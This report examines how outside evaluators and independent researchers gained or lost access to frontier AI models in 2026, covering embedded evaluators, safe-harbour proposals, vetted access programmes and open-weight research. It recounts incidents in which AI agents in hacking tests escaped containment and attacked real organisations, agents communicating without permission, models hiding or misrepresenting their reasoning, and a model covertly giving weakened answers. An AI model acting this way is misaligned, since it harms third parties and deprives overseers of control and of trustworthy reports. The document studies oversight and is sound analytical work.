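On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

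The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, METR had objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The team found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

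If that estimate is right, late reviews are becoming less useful. At twice the earlier pace, the 16 weeks between July 15 and METR's November review would contain as much progress as 32 weeks did before. Across METR's range, they would equal about 21 to 48 weeks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is mainly commercial, although someone worried about a race to build more powerful AI could also see it as a safety measure. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers can check much less of the reasoning than METR could.

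METR had far less to work with in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had API access for 10 business days, half the 20 days set out in the EU's Code of Practice, and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). It also tried to assess whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model. A tester can measure a model's skills through an API, but needs internal records and conversations with staff to learn how much those skills have changed the company's work.

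The public still knows most about models it can already use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest general update on AI research abilities, covers public models. Since the pilot, there appears to be no published account of outsiders testing the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Google or Meta, apart from tests before a launch.

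### Deep access under tight security

| Period in 2026 | Company | Outsiders | Access | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | Best internal models, raw reasoning traces and answers about internal use | May 19 |
| February to March | Anthropic | One METR employee for three weeks | Internal systems, including agent monitoring | March 26 |
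| July to August | OpenAI | One METR and one Redwood employee for three weeks | Internal agent monitoring | October 22 |
| From October | Anthropic | Six METR employees | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | November 5 |

Tighter security did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from giving outsiders access. Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's about six months after it began moving engineers into security and related work. In 2025, OpenAI restricted what its employees could see, but the following year it let two outsiders test its internal monitoring.

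Charnock and colleagues argue that bringing testers inside a company allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. The drawback for testers is that the company could in principle watch everything they do on its equipment.

But very few people have had such access. The two placements involved three positions in total, and Anthropic's later arrangement began with six people from one organisation. Security is probably one reason, since each additional person could leak information. Staff time and trust probably matter too, and a company will find it easiest to trust people it already knows.

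That familiarity can weaken a tester's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

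Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold by July. METR was evidently willing to reach an awkward conclusion and able to publish it. The point about revocable authority still holds, because METR and Redwood entered by invitation and had no right to return. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee, but a bank can't send its examiners away.

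Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns. Neither three-week placement was designed to provide this. Anthropic has promised ongoing access but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

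Anthropic is also bringing in other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for many more evaluators than METR has. But a business partner investing that much alongside Anthropic may have more to lose from a damaging report than a nonprofit that takes no payment for its evaluations.

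## How the 2026 testing incidents affected outside access

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI had run some of the tests internally, and outside testers with access to versions of the models with fewer safeguards had run others. The developers had to decide within weeks what access outsiders could keep.

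The summer of 2026 comes closest to a direct test of whether security concerns reduce scrutiny, because decisions about access followed known security failures. But it tests only the effect of containment failures, since none of the three reported a stolen model.

### The failures at OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI

OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure its models' maximum ability to exploit software flaws. During this work, agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21. No outside tester took part, so the incident gave OpenAI no particular reason to distrust outsiders.

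The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents happened in a test environment run by Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. OpenAI's models also attacked a real website during tests at Irregular.

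In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only because it was preparing for the review.

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing and found no resulting harm.

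These tests also revealed behavior that the developers' own checks had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found in the Irregular incidents. Stricter containment makes outside tests safer but could also make such discoveries less likely.

### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR published the team's report on August 26.

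OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations the day before. These six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the bad behavior.

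The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems.

Within these limits, the team still got access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, all with raw reasoning traces. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of which the team already had.

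To check OpenAI's selection of transcripts, the investigators randomly picked 100 of the agents' messages to each other and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. After allowing for gaps within transcripts, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They still relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction.

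OpenAI also gave the team GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters against hacking, which had hindered the investigation at first. The team called this access crucial. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the team needed the higher limit to have AI agents do most of the analysis.

Those agents were not ideal investigators. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in. The team noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

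### The reasons for the limits

The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had announced on July 28 that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access, and it told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

OpenAI plausibly locked the model away to contain it, since it had just taken part in a serious break-in. Some critics suspect that OpenAI also wanted to protect research secrets. The decision would serve both purposes, so it doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI could perhaps have let the team run the model in a sealed environment with simulated tools, which would have addressed the containment concern.

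Intellectual property was the stated reason for most of the limits on publication. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. These limits left readers with less detail but did not stop the team from seeing the evidence.

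OpenAI explained the dates differently, saying the period began when a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when every action occurred. The investigators instead estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

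### Whether the investigation set a good precedent

Critics objected that the scope left out the more important events. Agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Those events matter at least as much as the break-in at Hugging Face to someone worried about a company losing control of its AI. Critics also thought the team was too small, and doubted that a report OpenAI could redact was independent.

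METR and Redwood thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". They began while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, spoke in depth with nine of its researchers, and received more data when they asked for it. But they also acknowledged worrying that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

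METR's own proposal for such investigations supports part of the criticism. According to The Decoder, METR said that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI provided interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but not access to the main model or that much time. METR also saw value in narrower early investigations that quickly give the public basic facts, and this one fits that description.

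The exercise is a good precedent for involving outsiders early and responding to their requests, but companies should not treat it as a precedent for deciding which events outsiders may investigate.

Anthropic's experience shows that investigators can miss a lot if they can't run the model. In July, Anthropic reported that one of its internal research models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the transcript, and it kept attacking in most of these reruns. The model was less cautious than the original transcript had suggested. METR and Redwood could not run the same check on OpenAI's research model.

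Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A month later, it also acknowledged two alignment problems: recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents at Irregular. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. These terms are considerably better than OpenAI's on time and scope.

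Researchers without an agreement also gained some access, because Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular. In July it had said it could not yet release the other transcripts, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. That reason is unrelated to theft of weights or commercial secrets.

UK AISI also planned to have METR review its incident. METR would then have investigated failures at two developers and a government institute. Few other organisations would have comparable experience, so it could be hard to find anyone able to check METR's judgments.

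### Which tests stopped, and for how long

| Tests | Who stopped them | When they stopped | When they resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own cyber tests | Anthropic | July 23 | After a brief pause |
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Anthropic | July 23 or later | By August 31 |
| The affected tests at Irregular | Irregular | By August 4 | Not stated |
| UK AISI's highest-risk cyber tests | UK AISI | After the incident of July 28 | Around October 1 |

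Accounts of Anthropic's pause differ slightly. Anthropic said on July 30 that it had stopped all cyber tests a week earlier, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a halt to tests that could reach the internet. By August 31, Anthropic was describing a pause in outside cyber tests of unreleased models and a brief pause in its own cyber tests, so outside testers seem to have waited longer than employees.

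The pause for outsiders lasted at most 39 days. But testers often get only about a week with a model before its release, so a cyber tester could have missed all of that time.

This is the clearest case of outside testers losing access because of a security failure, and Anthropic's stated reason for the pause is convincing. The company paused the kind of test that had gone wrong and resumed it once new precautions were in place. It would have had little reason to restore access so soon if it had mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny.

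UK AISI's pause in its highest-risk tests was probably longer, at about two months, and it was the institute's own decision. A shortage of outside tests during those months therefore doesn't necessarily mean developers refused access.

### New conditions for testers

Some of Anthropic's new conditions should make the tests better as well as safer. Testers must seal the environment, monitor runs as they happen, and confirm that each task has a solution. Agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the rules, and testers learn nothing about a model's ability when it fails such a task. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

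Testers must also tell the model what it may and may not do. Telling the model "you have no internet access" can mislead it if someone has left a connection open, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

The conditions cover partners who run cyber tests with their own tools and environments. They don't apply to customers using Claude with its normal safeguards, so a researcher who studies the public product isn't affected.

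AISI announced on October 1, 2026, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Testing a model without internet access could make some results less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and the model may look less capable without it. UK AISI hopes to limit the problem by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

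Several UK AISI teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. Few small testers could match those resources, so even without a formal ban, the new rules could concentrate cyber testing of unreleased models in a few large organisations. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running such tests safely, which might make them easier for others to run.

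### OpenAI's review of outside testing

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would spend the coming weeks reviewing its approach to outside tests. The review would cover how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. OpenAI also planned to discuss shared standards with government institutes, independent testers and other labs.

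Another subject was how quickly testers should report incidents. OpenAI learned of the UK AISI incident on August 3, six days after the institute discovered it. A developer that expects prompt warnings might be more willing to provide a model without safeguards, because it could cut off access before an agent did more damage.

OpenAI did not announce a pause in outside testing and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the review by early December, so it is unclear whether it now refuses requests it would have granted before.

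The incidents don't seem to have ended OpenAI's work with Irregular or UK AISI. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published about five weeks after Irregular reported its incident to OpenAI, describes work by both testers, though some of it may have taken place before the incidents.

The agents in these incidents ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the incidents are not direct evidence of how Google would treat testers after a similar failure.

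### Access that grew after the incidents

METR's access increased that autumn, despite its own security problems. In August, it disclosed that attackers had probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses after the theft of its API key. It still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and Anthropic brought in a six-person METR team in October.

Anthropic said it did this because of a commitment it had made in September to stronger outside assessment, and because of the White House accord it had signed that month. It did not cite the incidents, though they may have encouraged it. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

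METR's right to publish improved along with its access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published on October 20 under an older arrangement. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR describes only a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. But Anthropic removed a lot from the November assessment and nothing from the October review, so the better terms did not lead to a fuller public report.

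### UK AISI's loss of access in September

In September, UK AISI reportedly lost early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna because of a White House request, not because of the institute's security. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched the three models on September 22.

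A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The July incident might have made American officials more cautious about UK AISI, but the official did not mention the incident. METR tested Opus 5.5 before the launch, so Anthropic was evidently willing to give some outsiders access.

A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal when testers have only a few days before a launch. UK AISI also hadn't resumed its riskiest cyber tests, so it could not have run its full set even if it had received the models. By December it was publishing cyber tests of OpenAI's models again. AISI said it expected to test other labs' models, but did not say whose or when.

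## Researchers without a testing agreement

Most people who study frontier models have no testing agreement with the companies that build them. They can test a model only after it goes on sale, with the same safeguards any customer gets. Unlike METR and Apollo, they rarely need a company's approval to publish. But a company can close their accounts or decide not to sell a model at all.

### The public service, access programmes and bug bounties

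Independent researchers have found serious flaws in commercial models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples, including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages and ways to use a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards without detection.

Much of this work broke the companies' terms of service. In early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking, and companies could close a researcher's account without explanation or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. Replacing suspended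 accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

The paper shows that suspensions happened but gives no count, and it withholds most details to protect the researchers. It also draws on informal conversations with the authors' colleagues who had gone ahead with such research, so it could not measure how many people the terms had deterred.

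Researchers also need a model to stay the same, and companies change or withdraw the models behind their APIs. If a second team can't repeat a result, the first team may have made a mistake or the company may have altered the model. Longpre and colleagues list this as a common difficulty but document no particular case. (Researchers can avoid it by downloading an open-weight model.)

Some companies run programmes that offer free credits or deeper access. Applicants may never hear that they were rejected, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. Anthropic gives credits to scientists through its AI for Science programme, but it chooses the recipients itself after a biosecurity check, and its decisions are final.

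Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws of a kind the company specifies. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the company's safeguards across many questions, on subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic invited researchers from an earlier round and let others apply for an invitation. This is a good way to test one set of safeguards, but it doesn't help someone who doubts a claim the company hasn't put up for testing.

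### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who followed published rules. These would include reporting flaws promptly, leaving other users' data alone and keeping sensitive details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under the proposal, a company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic had kept in their existing policies.

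Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to penalise researchers' accounts. It can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, so universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Otherwise, the company could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, ideally with an independent reviewer.

The paper argues that malicious users would gain nothing, because the protection depends on a later judgment of what a person did. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for accounts, because the model has already answered by the time anyone judges the user's conduct. The delay hardly matters if the answer is an insult, but a working cyberattack may already have done damage. The paper accepts that companies may need to review some exemptions in advance.

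After an early draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the paper still described the scope as unclear. Since then, companies have put more effort into vetting people before letting them use a model's most dangerous abilities. The companies do this vetting themselves, so a researcher still depends on the company whose claims they may want to dispute.

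### A hidden limit on AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. In a paragraph of the 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that when Fable detected a request about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

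That share is tiny, but it would have included many of the requests an outsider would use to measure how well Fable can do AI research, an ability for which Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold. An independent tester could have published a score that was too low, with no way of knowing it. A visible refusal harms a test much less, because the tester can count it or leave it out.

Researchers objected within hours of the launch. Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it in place. Requests that trigger it now fall back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* asked for a programme that would let academics and nonprofit staff use the model without the limit. One reader commented that a question about a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning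 had triggered the limit. This is a single anecdote, though Anthropic had warned of more false alarms.

Anthropic defended the hidden limit as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The terms, as quoted in the discussion *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, forbid customers from developing competing products, including AI models. Like Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment, the limit can be defended on safety grounds but also protects the company from competitors, and neither purpose has much to do with preventing theft of model weights.

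### Models for selected organisations

Independent researchers can work around a filter or at least report it, but they cannot test a model that a company withholds entirely. The table shows the main cases in 2026.

| Period | What the company withheld | Who could use it | Place of safety researchers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | Not a listed group, though UK AISI had access | Misuse for cyberattacks |
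| June 12 to about July 1 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | No access as customers | US government's cybersecurity concerns |
| From September | GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | A handful of partners | Selected organisations tested Astra | Misuse |
| Autumn | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted security specialists and life scientists | Eligible if they work in those fields | Misuse |
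| November | New Anthropic frontier models | Not the general public | Selected evaluators work inside the company | Filters against misuse not good enough |
| Under debate in November | Future models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Perhaps employees only | Undecided | Difficulty of controlling the models |

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview because of the software they run. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in that software before attackers did. They could learn a great deal about the model's hacking ability, but Anthropic had not recruited them to check its safety claims.

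Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) lists safety testers among the priorities for future expansions. The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly providers of critical infrastructure. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

A developer that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable the model is, so there is good reason to check the claim. UK AISI's simulated attacks supported the claim about Mythos Preview, but an academic who doubted the institute's methods could not repeat the attacks.

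OpenAI at first took a more open approach. In April 2026 it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving people who passed stricter checks access to more powerful tools. The highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing software flaws.

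The contrast shrank as OpenAI's models improved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, as it prepared to launch Astra, planned to give the model's most advanced hacking abilities to only a handful of partners. This suggests that the two companies' earlier difference reflected how dangerous each thought its model was as much as their attitudes to outsiders. OpenAI still sold Astra without those abilities, so independent researchers could at least study the public version.

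### Who qualifies for vetted access

Anthropic's programme for security work has grown far beyond the original Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lets individual researchers apply for its lowest tier, Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. They need a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For researchers who study software vulnerabilities, this is a large improvement on April, when only selected organisations could use a model of this class.

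Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Someone who wants to measure how well Claude can attack a network would probably need the next tier, Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Applicants must confirm that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' in-house attack teams, security testing firms and government teams. A university can apply as an organisation, but a university lab doesn't fit any of these categories well.

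For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. It can narrow or withdraw access at any tier "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording in 2024. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Retaining data makes sense for catching attackers, but it conflicts with testers' wish to keep their questions secret from the developer.

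OpenAI judges applicants to Daybreak, its programme for security users, partly on their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A researcher who wants to study whether a model deceives its users may do poorly on that criterion.

Vetting also determines which published figures outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They score 75.3% and 74.6% on one set of scientific tasks, so an ordinary customer can learn a lot about the model from Fable. But Anthropic reports a hacking score, 76.3%, only for Mythos, because Fable's safeguards interfere with the test, so ordinary customers can't check that figure.

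### Paused releases and internal-only models

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. His reason was that Anthropic's filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause did not cover models already on sale, but independent researchers can't examine the new ones until it ends.

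Some outsiders are better placed because Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture in the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for AI legislation. Embedding lets a few organisations learn much more than they could from a public release, while everyone else has to rely on what those organisations publish.

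Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described some internal models as difficult or impossible to control in tests. The main concern is loss of control, which is a separate risk from customer misuse. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

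One idea is to keep the models inside the companies and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Outsiders could then check some results but not the model behind them. In November, for example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to Claude. But Mills's sources also say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, and nobody can detect this from a finished proof.

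### Deeper tests by fewer people

An embedded team can read internal records and question staff, which no customer can do. But a large number of public users can try far more things, with more varied methods, than one team would think of, and many of them don't depend on the company for their next project. A company that replaces public access with a few embedded teams loses most of that variety.

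The suspension of Fable 5 shows what wide access to a model can reveal and why companies fear it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, confident in its safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic later said the government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

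Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, so the finding made the model safer. Amazon was not a typical outsider, since its cloud division was a Glasswing partner. But the discovery came after Anthropic's own checks had left the company confident enough to launch. Independent researchers also lost access for almost three weeks because of the discovery, which gives anyone who finds a serious flaw a reason to hesitate before reporting it.

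The developers' case for accepting fewer checks is that a public release gives attackers the same model as researchers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said that it did not have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of hacking abilities like the model's, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted defenders to fix their software first. If a single attack could affect 100 million people, it is reasonable to delay academic research by some months.

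This is a good reason to keep unknown users out, but a weaker reason to exclude safety researchers whom the company could vet. Anthropic already aims to check an individual's identity and security work in two days. It offers Mythos 5.2 through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. A researcher in neither field who wants to study whether the model is honest has no obvious place to apply.

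## Open-weight models in independent safety research

Researchers who can't get deep access to a closed model can download an open-weight one instead. They run it on their own computers, so no company can close their account or veto their paper. But findings about Meta's Llama may not hold for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### What a downloaded model allows

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed several hundred AI papers for a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They found 258, published between 2019 and 2024, whose research required a model's weights. Researchers fine-tuned the model in about 67% of these papers and examined its internals in 27%. In others, they compressed models, merged them, or tested them on different hardware.

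Papers on closed models varied much less. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. In a separate search, Miller and colleagues found eight papers that had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's paid service. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, let customers change only a handful of settings, and didn't show them what changed inside the model. Researchers can't use it to test new training methods they have invented.

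A downloaded model also stays the same for as long as the researcher keeps the file. Charnock and colleagues point out that lasting access to one version makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best test runs, because others can repeat the tests.

Researchers still need hardware to run open-weight models, but most of the ones Miller and colleagues looked at have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics chip or a small cluster.

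### A study that needed the weights

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how a model's safety behavior is entangled with the way it represents different languages. It is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The study used three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers first had to read each model's activations, which they could not have done through a closed interface that returns only text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for 100 million tokens would take up about 26 terabytes, while the model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes. People who have the weights can compute activations as needed and then discard them.

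Next came a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into parts that people may be able to interpret. It turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = keep-largest(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The "keep-largest" step sets all but the largest entries to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few entries of f are active at a time, each may come to represent something recognisable, such as text in French or a request for something harmful. The researchers trained one autoencoder for each layer of Llama and Qwen, 60 in all.

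For Gemma, the researchers saved a lot of computing by using Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google had already trained and released for all 42 layers. But an autoencoder is useful only to someone who can read the activations of the model it was trained on, so outsiders could do little with a similar set for Google's closed Gemini models.

A researcher with the weights can also steer the model away from one of these features and see whether it still refuses. Outsiders who had to do this through a company's interface could use only the tools the company had built.

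### How much research depends on open models

No one seems to have published a count of which models safety and interpretability papers use. The closest is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of 1,026 findings about existing models, drawn from papers at a major machine learning conference in 2024 and 2025. Researchers studied the Llama, GPT and Mistral families most, so they haven't abandoned closed models. But almost none of the findings about closed models came from changing something inside the model and observing the effect.

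Most findings about open models didn't come from such experiments either. Researchers usually measured something and compared it across models or conditions, though some of these measurements also require the weights. The catalog is limited because one AI model extracted the findings and another checked them, and because the search covered only about the top 15% of papers ranked by a keyword score.

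A cruder count, Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model*, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers. Mentions of Llama peaked at 2.66% of papers in late 2024, and mentions of Qwen had risen to 1.52% by the second quarter of 2026. A mention doesn't mean that a paper used the model, and the search misses many papers that name their models only in the main text.

Seven safety and interpretability papers from September 2025 to November 2026 give a rough idea of current practice. They are the study of safety and language, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), *Paved with True Intents* (2026), *DataShield* (2026) and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). All seven used Llama. At least six used Qwen, five Gemma, three gpt-oss and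 one DeepSeek. At least two also queried closed models through an API.

These seven papers are not a random sample. At least one turned up in a search for Llama, Gemma and Qwen by name, which biases the sample toward those families. Kimi, a leading Chinese family from Moonshot, seems to be missing from all seven, perhaps partly because of its size.

### How well the results carry over

The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models' scores on December 3, 2026, and looked up when a closed model sold to the public had first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

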